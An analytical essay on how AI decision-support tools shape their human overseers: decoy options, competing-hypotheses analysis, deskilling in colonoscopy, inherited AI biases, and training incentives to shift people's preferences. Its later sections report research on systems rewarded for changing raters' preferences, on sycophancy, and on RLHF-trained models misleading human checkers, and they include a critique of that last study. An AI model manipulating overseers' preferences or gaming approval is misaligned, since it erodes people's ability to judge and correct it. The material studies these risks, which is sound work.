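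According to MSNBC, other officials contradicted the Times report, saying that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had explained the advantages and disadvantages of killing Soleimani and made clear that he was in favour. If that is right, at least one of the people presenting the options meant this one seriously. Both accounts could be partly true, since the staff who drew up the list may have had different aims from the secretary who presented it. All these accounts come from unnamed officials, who had reasons to claim credit for the strike or to distance themselves from it. CNAS's *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani?* (2020), a commentary from an American think tank, is suitably cautious, saying only that officials were "perhaps hoping" to push Trump towards a middle course.

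If the Times report is accurate, the tactic seemed to work at first, because Trump chose the more moderate airstrikes. But he still knew about the extreme option when circumstances changed, and the officials who had listed it were apparently not ready for him to choose it. Someone who adds a decoy option needs to be willing to carry it out. The same applies when software fills the last line of a menu with a weak plan to make the others look better. The menu may not have caused the strike, though, because Trump's more hawkish advisers might have suggested it anyway.

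### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Richards Heuer, who had spent decades at the CIA, devised a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain have taught it widely.

The analyst starts by listing all the plausible hypotheses and all the important evidence. Each hypothesis gets a column in a table and each piece of evidence gets a row. The analyst then works along each row, rating how well the evidence fits every hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). A table for early October 1973 might have looked like this, with invented ratings:

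| Evidence | Only an exercise | War to defeat Israel | Limited war to force talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's air force is too weak to match Israel's | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Egyptian troops are gathering at the Suez Canal | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Documents point to preparations for war | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Next, the analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. Evidence of troops at the canal would be removed, because armies gather for exercises as well as wars. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Positive ratings don't count, because the same evidence can support several hypotheses and people easily find support for what they already believe.

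The analyst should then check whether the result depends on one or two doubtful pieces of evidence, and report how likely each hypothesis is, including the ones that did badly. Finally, the analyst should list future events that would change the ranking, such as the families of Soviet advisers leaving Egypt.

Limited war ranks first in this table, with no evidence against it. But if the analyst had never thought of a limited war, the last column would be missing and "only an exercise" would rank first. Even careful use of the technique would then have produced a reassuring but wrong answer. Heuer told analysts to begin with all the possibilities, but the technique can only rank the hypotheses someone has listed.

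With a column for ordinary rockets, it could have helped analysts assess the Iraqi tubes. They thought that Iraq's use of middlemen to buy the tubes pointed to a secret nuclear programme. But sanctions also banned Iraq from importing such tubes for rockets, so it would have needed middlemen either way. An analyst comparing the two explanations should have seen that this evidence fitted both and removed it.

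### How well the technique works

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took the organisation's half-day training in the technique and used it on a problem. The other half used whatever approach they liked and took the training afterwards.

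The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 of the man's characteristics, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answer, the Conda tribe, which had a 46% chance.

| | Used the technique | Did not use it |
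|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

The trained analysts followed some good habits much more often but were not clearly better at finding the right tribe. They were also much less likely to use the population shares, probably because the technique has no step for them. If one tribe is nine times as large as another, then without other evidence a randomly chosen person is nine times as likely to belong to it.

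The researchers also asked the same analysts for the percentage chance that the man belonged to each tribe. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% for analysts trained in the technique and 154% for the untrained group. The untrained group was also slightly more accurate, but both differences may have been due to chance. The trained analysts were far better at rating how useful each fact was, but their final answers were no more accurate.

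Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of adding up just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted the supporting evidence too, which Dhami and colleagues consider an improvement because it uses more of the information. The experiment therefore shows how the technique works when real analysts use it after a short course, not how it would work if they followed every step.

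Dhami and colleagues argue that the technique should do better on a tidy problem like this one than on real intelligence work, where evidence may be missing or deliberately misleading. That seems right about the calculations, but it may underestimate how much the technique could help people who already have a favourite explanation. The technique is meant to weaken that preference, and the participants in the experiment had no long-held belief that the man was a Conda.

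Earlier studies give only limited support for that idea. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 people in which the technique reduced bias towards an initial hypothesis among people without analytical experience, but not among those with it. The experienced group started with less bias to correct.

The tribe problem also came with all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether the technique helps people think of a missing one. Research with 27 junior engineers measured how many hypotheses people produced, and those who used the technique did not consistently do better than those who used other methods. The group was small and had no intelligence experience, but the result gives little reason to expect the technique to help people think of missing hypotheses.

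### Devil's advocates and rival teams

An agency can also ask one person (a devil's advocate) or a group (a "red team") to argue against the accepted view. The WMD Commission supported red teams and wanted them "licensed to be troublesome", but called them at best an incomplete solution. It thought analysts also needed to consider other explanations for each piece of evidence as it came in, because if a red team arrives only at the end, everyone may have already made up their minds.

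A rival team can have the same blind spot as the people it challenges. In 1976, the CIA let a group of outside experts known as Team B reassess the Soviet threat using secret intelligence. The members were mostly hardliners and concluded that the threat was greater than the CIA had thought. The WMD Commission considered this a flaw, because a contrarian team should not argue only for a harder line. A similar team in 2002 might have asked whether Iraq had even more weapons than analysts had estimated.

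A devil's advocate may not supply the missing alternative either. In 1973, one could have argued that Egypt would attack, and a colleague could have answered that it didn't have the aircraft. The argument would have been much stronger if someone had suggested a war that didn't require them. People with different kinds of knowledge about a subject may be more useful here than someone whose job is to disagree.

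Competition between agencies produced some useful doubts about Iraq, and the commission found that the dissenting views were at least somewhat closer to the truth. It also warned that separate agencies aren't necessarily independent. Western intelligence services had shared reports without always revealing their sources, so several could repeat one informant's story and appear to confirm it.

### What carries over to AI

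None of these tests involved AI, so they don't show whether a language model would add missing hypotheses or strengthen the leading one. The Oklahoma researchers' 1979 system added only explanations that other people had already written down, and most explanations on a list from weapons experts in 2002 would have been based on the assumption that Iraq was hiding something.

A language model trained on what people had published by then would probably also have rated it unlikely that Iraq was bluffing about having weapons. But if an analyst had asked it for ten different reasons why Iraq might obstruct inspectors, it might well have included a bluff, because a model can list an explanation without rating it as likely. The bluff could still have been dropped later, when someone asked for the three most probable explanations or the software shortened the list automatically.

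The wording of the request would also matter. In early 2002, the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons programmes. Jervis points out that people looking for something are more likely to find it, whether or not it is there. During the Second World War, British intelligence avoided this by asking its agents about a suspected German weapon in neutral terms. An analyst who asks a model to "summarise the evidence that Iraq is rearming" makes the CIA's mistake, and may get a convincing summary even if the evidence is poor.

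A system that combines several judgements into one answer could repeat the mistakes of the Iraq estimate. Suppose one model identifies a building from a photograph, a second uses that label to assess the threat, and a third recommends an action. If each passes on only its conclusion, the overseer won't know that the recommendation depends on an uncertain identification. At Minab, the people who checked the target similarly started from a wrong label.

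The comparison has limits. Egypt and Iraq were trying to mislead the analysts, whereas the woman with the biscuit tin would probably have told anyone who asked about her pills. Intelligence analysts also try to find out which explanation is true, while a doctor may have several good plans and can do well without seeing all of them. And analysts can object without being asked, as the lieutenant did in 1973, but discharge software won't normally warn users that its menu leaves out home visits.

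Inquiries also investigate disasters much more often than successes. Jervis warns that studying failures alone can't establish what caused them, because the same habits may be just as common when analysts are right. Assuming that a country will keep behaving as it has is usually sensible, and an agency that gave every strange alternative equal attention would raise many false alarms. Hospitals can more easily find out how often an option missing from their software's menu matters, because staff can compare the menus for past patients with lists of plans they made independently.

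## How use changes overseers' preferences and skills

A hospital can check whether its software's menu omits options by comparing it with plans that staff write independently, but this works only if the software hasn't already changed which plans staff think of. Doctors who have read the same kinds of plan every day for two years may write those same kinds when asked for a fresh list. The hospital would then wrongly conclude that the menu leaves nothing out.

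Using decision-support software could change a doctor in several ways. She might rate a plan more highly because the software gave it a high score. She might keep making the software's mistakes once it is off. She might come to care more about whether patients return within thirty days and less about what they want. Or she might lose the ability to write a good plan herself. Evidence for one of these changes isn't evidence for the others, since a doctor's rating can shift briefly without any change in what she values.

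*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, which tend to last longest. It also reviews research on how choosing something makes people like it more. This happens mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, so a doctor with no view about two similar drugs is probably easier to shift than one with strong views about dying at home.

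### Ratings that follow a prediction

Streaming sites often predict how much a customer will like a programme. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether seeing the prediction changes the customer's opinion. In two of its three laboratory experiments, people saw a prediction that the researchers had altered, watched a television programme and rated it straight afterwards.

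The ratings moved towards the prediction, which is an example of anchoring, where people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect was linear, so doubling the change to a prediction roughly doubled the shift in ratings. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the number as information about the programme.

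A viewer who gives a programme four stars instead of three may have enjoyed it more, or may just have been unsure which number to pick. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that anyone's taste in television had changed a week later. But they do suggest that a hospital shouldn't test its software by asking doctors to rate plans whose scores they have already seen, because knowing the scores would make the doctors more likely to agree with them.

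### Mistakes that outlast the AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked at sets of twelve faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

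The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. A model that can't find a reliable pattern can still improve its score by guessing the more common answer. When the researchers trained a classifier on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased classifier for 300 rounds. In each round they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of rounds and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that round, so they weren't copying it but had picked up its bias. People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such drift. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, only 55.3% of initial answers in the last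 block were "sad".

A doctor can take the sensible precaution of drafting a plan before looking at the software's plans. This may protect her idea that day, as the metaphor experiments suggested, but after several months her drafts may start to resemble the software's anyway.

The size of the effect varied. In another task, people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving right. One algorithm overstated the share by about 25 percentage points, and people's estimates rose by only 2 points. In a follow-up where people worked only with that algorithm, and for longer, their estimates rose by about 5 points on average. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal.

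In these experiments, people still had the AI when they gave their answers. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, took it away partway through. Participants judged from pictures of invented tissue samples whether each patient had an invented disease, based on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI was right about five sixths of the pictures in the first two experiments but always wrong about one type, which had a 60–40 split. The task was easy enough that people without the AI rarely made mistakes. The researchers later announced that the AI was off, and everyone continued without it.

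Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test with a few changes, including a warning for some participants that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the type of picture that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI in first phase | 35% | 18% |
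| 2023, second | Never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI in first phase | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | AI in first phase, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI in first phase, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The errors persisted, though in two of the three experiments they fell considerably within 25 pictures. People also applied the AI's mistake to new pictures that were evenly split between dark and light cells and had no right answer. Noticing the AI's errors didn't reliably protect people, since 81% of those in the third 2023 experiment said they had spotted some. Practicing without the AI first didn't reliably protect them either. People who did so in that experiment got 7% of the critical pictures wrong on their own, but 37% once they started using the AI.

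The evidence that the warning helped is mixed. Vicente and Matute point out that in the last phase of the 2026 experiment, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the comparison that matters is between the warned and unwarned groups, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. An earlier experiment in the same paper is more convincing because the warned participants clearly made fewer of these errors overall.

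One laboratory ran all of these tissue experiments, on students and online volunteers, and did not retest the participants the next day. The 2026 online sessions lasted about 14 minutes. Glickman and Sharot also say further research must establish how long the effect they found lasts. The invented patients in the tissue experiments never got better or worse, whereas real doctors sometimes learn that a plan failed. Evidence from trained staff is limited. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong's team thought the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and begun to use them.

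### Opinions and values

Software that helps people write can influence what they think as well as what they say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested the next few words as they typed, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

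People took the survey immediately after writing, so some may only have wanted to be consistent with their post. A follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, included two experiments with 2,582 people on topics such as the death penalty. Attitudes shifted again, and more than when people read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. Most people didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

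If this carries over to hospitals, a doctor who lets the software draft her reasons for a plan may end up believing them more than if she had only read them. But people can change their opinions without changing their values. Someone who encounters a good argument about social media may want the same things for society as before but have a different idea of how to get them. Green and Chen's loan experiment came closer to showing a change in values, because it found that a score changed how much weight people gave to risk, but they didn't check whether this lasted when people no longer saw the score.

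*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, looked directly for changes in values in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

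A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. A language model rated that potential in each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". Asking the assistant to draft a technical document would be rated "none", while telling it "I only trust your ethical guidance" would be rated "severe" for distorted value judgements.

The most common kind of severe case, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. People usually asked the assistant who was right, whether to leave a partner or what to write, and accepted the answer, rather than resisting pressure from it.

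The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in this sample where someone's value judgements had become distorted.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the method could detect such a change only if the person recognised it and told the assistant in the same conversation. People whose values had shifted would probably be content with their new ones and have nothing to report. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point and treat their figures as a lower bound. They couldn't follow people across conversations, so the study provides little evidence about gradual change.

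In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where people had acted against their values, presumably because many of them regretted it. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has left the user's judgement intact, which matters if a company trains its models on such ratings.

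*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, found that flattering AI can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. Someone who never seriously considers apologising has a smaller consideration set, even if the assistant never advised against it.

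### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A review of 20 randomised trials found that this raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

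Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied what happens when doctors who have been using AI in colonoscopies work without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

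Before they started using the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study of existing records, and doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI or avoid it. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate of adenomas, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, other trends over time or a changed mix of patients could still explain the drop.

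The drop may also be less dangerous than it looks. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, was nearly the same in both periods, and doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, but they are no sign that doctors had begun to miss the most serious growths.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word, because three months seems a short time in which to lose a skill practised for decades. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a marker on the screen, and paid less attention on days when none would appear. A lapse of attention might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study didn't include a later period with the AI permanently removed.

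A Norwegian trial did. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Their measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
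|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. This adjustment almost eliminated the inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain. Three of them, who had all started below the group's average, did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

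The trial is the better test of a lasting loss because it was planned in advance and removed the AI completely. But it doesn't refute the Polish result. Its results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The two studies used different software and measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian doctors didn't switch between days with AI and days without it. Together, the studies suggest that some loss is possible but not inevitable.

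Apart from Kwong's case study, these are the only studies here in which trained people made decisions with real consequences for someone else. But they measured how often doctors spot a growth, which is a different skill from thinking of a missing treatment plan. The chess experiment came closer to measuring that second skill. Players who had received the best move did worse on their own immediately afterwards, but the experiment followed this effect only within a game.

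Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if it was essential for seeing the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on them. An overseer's skill often meets that condition. A doctor who can no longer write a discharge plan unaided will also find it hard to notice when none of the software's options is good, so the hospital loses both a backup for the software and a check on it.

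### Learning or sour grapes

Changes in overseers' preferences can also come from good training, as when a junior doctor spends two years with an excellent consultant and comes to want different things for her patients. Much of the evidence fits this more favourable view of AI's influence. The accurate algorithm in the dots task improved people's own estimates, and AI helped inexperienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps while they were using it. Glickman and Sharot add that copying even a biased AI can be rational for people who have reason to think it is better at the task than they are. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately change people's preferences, for example to discourage smoking.

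In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described a less welcome change, in which people stop wanting what they think they can't have, usually without noticing why. He called such preferences adaptive. In the fable behind the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox is then satisfied, so asking it whether it is satisfied won't reveal the problem.

Suppose a doctor used to order home visits, but the hospital's new software has no code for them and arranging one by phone takes half an hour. A year later she says, sincerely, that home visits were never much use. She may have learned this from her patients, or she may have come to value home visits less because the software made them hard to order.

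Elster suggested checking what happens when the option returns. If the doctor had learned that home visits don't work, adding an "Order home visit" button wouldn't change her mind. If she had only adapted to not having them, she might soon want them again without any new evidence. A hospital could test this by asking doctors to rate home visits, adding the button for a randomly chosen half of them, and asking them all again a month later. Some doctors might take the new button as a sign that experts now recommend home visits, so it would help to tell both groups that the hospital had only made ordering easier.

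She also had little evidence to learn from except the few patients she remembers. The records have no code for home visits, so they can't show whether the visits worked.

Elster's test doesn't separate good learning from bad. The people in the tissue experiments kept making the AI's mistake when they worked without it, so they may well have learned something false. Anyone can check a judgment about a tissue picture by counting the cells, and a hospital can check discharge plans by comparing results over months or years. But no such check can show whether a doctor is right to care less than she used to about a patient's wish to stay at home. The hospital could at least tell her how her choices have changed since the software arrived and ask whether she agrees with the change.

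A doctor who trained on the software from the start may never have thought of a home visit. Unlike the fox, who knew about the grapes, she hasn't given up on anything, so her preferences aren't adaptive in Elster's sense. Telling her about home visits might be enough to make her consider them. Her older colleague already knows about them and would need a reason to reconsider.

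## Training AI on approval from people it has influenced

Suppose the discharge software has led the hospital's doctors to value home visits less, and its developer uses their approvals to train the next version. The doctors approve plans without home visits, so the training makes the software even less likely to propose them, and next year's doctors have even less reason to consider them. The developer may see nothing wrong, because the software keeps getting better at producing plans that doctors approve.

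Many AI systems learn from people's approval. When developers train a language model on people's ratings, they usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to score highly on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the ratings reflect what people preferred when the developer collected them. Developers can update them by collecting new ratings, but by then the system may have influenced the people who give them.

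### Preferences that can move

Training of this kind usually assumes that one fixed reward function describes what people want. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and the reward function gives the result a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change too. They add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's ratings. The system's action can change θ as well as the rest of the world:

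(state, θ) + action → (new state, new θ)

score = R_θ(state, action, new state)

A doctor can therefore give the same plan one score in January and another in December. Someone has to decide which score counts, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics.

An AI could follow either of two policies, or rules for choosing what to propose, over five rounds with one doctor. Policy A offers plans she already likes fairly well and doesn't change her preferences. Policy B offers plans she doesn't much like at first, but after the first round her preferences shift towards them.

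| | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 5 (each) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, her approval | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Policy B, her approval at the time | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Policy B, by her original preferences | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Software trained to maximise total approval would end up with policy B, although its plans would score only 0.4 throughout by the doctor's original preferences. This would happen as long as training tries both policies and reinforces the one that gets more approval, even if the developer doesn't intend it and the software has no concept of what the doctor prefers. Policy B changes what the overseer wants, whereas the proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model had to work around an overseer who wanted 5.

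Over two rounds, policy A would earn more approval than policy B, 1.4 to 1.3. Policy B pulls ahead in the third round, and its lead grows by 0.2 in every round after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case in which a person's preferences can shift once and never shift back. Maximising total approval will favour causing the shift if the system plans far enough ahead and can earn more approval per round in the long run after the shift than it ever could without it.

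### Which preferences should count

A developer could avoid policy B by changing what counts as success, but every alternative has its own problems. The last row of this table assumes that the doctor, judging by her final preferences, would rate all of policy B's plans at 0.9, including the one she disliked in round one.

| What counts | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the time, all rounds | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
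| Approval in the next round only | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| Original preferences, all rounds | 3.5 | 2.0 | A |
| Final preferences, all rounds | 3.5 | 4.5 | B |

Counting only the next round works here because policy B's gains come later. It fails when influence brings an immediate gain and does its damage afterwards. A third policy might earn 0.8 in round one with a plan that sounds impressive, then 0.5 in every later round because the doctor no longer trusts the software. Its total is only 2.8, but a rule that counts only the next round would choose it. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example, and note that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid it. A system trained under this rule also can't learn to do anything that takes a while to prove useful, such as persuading a doctor to try an unfamiliar plan.

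Using the doctor's original preferences also picks policy A. That seems right if the software wore her down, but not if policy B proposed home visits, which she thought were a waste of time until she saw how well her patients did. The numbers would be the same in both cases, so the rule would hold her to an opinion she had good reason to drop. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one when the developer measures his preferences, the rule favours keeping him that way, and even drawing him back in if he later changes his mind. Measuring again every year may not help, because Bob would say he wants to stay as he is.

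A system that follows someone's original preferences may still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there long after he had come to hate it.

Using people's final preferences is appealing because people often judge a decision better once they know how it turned out. But under this rule, any change in a person counts as a success if the person ends up pleased with it. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

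Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either allows influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as having no system under every set of preferences the person could come to have. If policy A has the same effect as having no system, policy B fails this test, because it scores 2.0 under the doctor's original preferences, while policy A scores 3.5. A change that she would welcome both before and after it happened would pass. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing passes. The analysis assumes that the developer knows exactly how people's preferences would change, which no real developer does. Carroll and colleagues reasonably see this as strengthening their conclusion, since even perfect knowledge leaves the choice of rule open.

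### Taking away the incentive

The idea goes back to work on recommendation systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that a news site can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its readers, or by changing who its readers are and what they like so that they become easier to predict. A developer who measures only accuracy rewards both methods equally.

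Krueger and colleagues say a system has an incentive to change readers whenever doing so would raise its score. They call the incentive "hidden" if the training method gives the system no way to learn from that benefit, for example because each update depends only on the latest click. They tested how easily a system learns to act on a hidden incentive with a small game that it plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the system half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A system that learns only from its current reward should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

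The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same as before. A copy that happened to cooperate benefited from its own earlier moves, so it scored well and survived. A company could do something similar without noticing if it trained each version of its software only on immediate approval but kept whichever version had the best approval figures after three months. That selection step could favour policy B.

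On a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that seeing a topic always makes people more interested in it. It therefore shows what a training method can exploit if people are malleable, but does not measure how malleable real readers are.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a way to remove the incentive altogether. Their method is for what they call "delicate" things, which are hard to set a target for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The developer calculates the system's score as if its actions had not changed those beliefs, instead of trying to specify the right ones. Policy B would then score 0.4 in every round, because the calculation ignores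 the change in the doctor's tastes, and training would choose policy A.

In the paper's example of the method, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The modified agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, discharge software could follow a doctor's new preferences after she changed her mind at a conference, which avoids some of the lock-in of using her original preferences forever.

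The hard part is estimating what the doctor's preferences would have been without the software. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish the effects their method needs. The developer has to add assumptions, and a poor guess about how doctors' opinions normally develop would give the wrong scores.

### Drift that nobody intended

When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the simulated news site, readers' preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they repeatedly showed readers the same topics.

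Deliberate influence and unintended drift are separate problems. These researchers call influence deliberate when a system's training favours an action because of its effect on people's preferences. Drift can happen without such training. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people picked up the classifier's bias even though nobody had trained it to change their judgements. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive to influence preferences makes a system safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They don't claim to have shown that preferences are stable.

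Accidental drift in doctors' preferences and a shift rewarded by training require different tests. To find drift, a hospital could compare doctors who use the software with similar doctors who don't, but that comparison can't show whether training rewarded the change. To test that, the developer could train one version on approval from doctors who use the software and another on approval from doctors who never have, then check whether the first shifts its users' preferences more. The result would affect the choice of fix, because varying the options the software shows might be enough to reduce accidental drift, but if training rewards a shift in preferences, the software may still produce it in another way.

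Trying to prevent all change in people's preferences would also be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The second system might withhold good evidence from a doctor because it could change her mind.

### What happened when researchers trained on approval

A well-known experiment seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People had three minutes to check each answer or ten to check each program. They approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often than before training, but it was hardly more likely to be correct. In one of the question-answering tests, they accepted 65% of wrong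 answers, up from 41%, and they accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment had serious flaws. The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it could score answers only on how convincing they sounded. When they fixed these problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the other two setups, but their result is a good reason not to use the original figures to estimate the effects of normal RLHF.

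The faulty version is still informative about situations where the judge can't check what matters. Training can then improve only how good an answer looks. A reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as a doctor who has never seen the patient's home. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was a realistic part of the design. That may be fair for some overseers, but the team's paper doesn't mention it.

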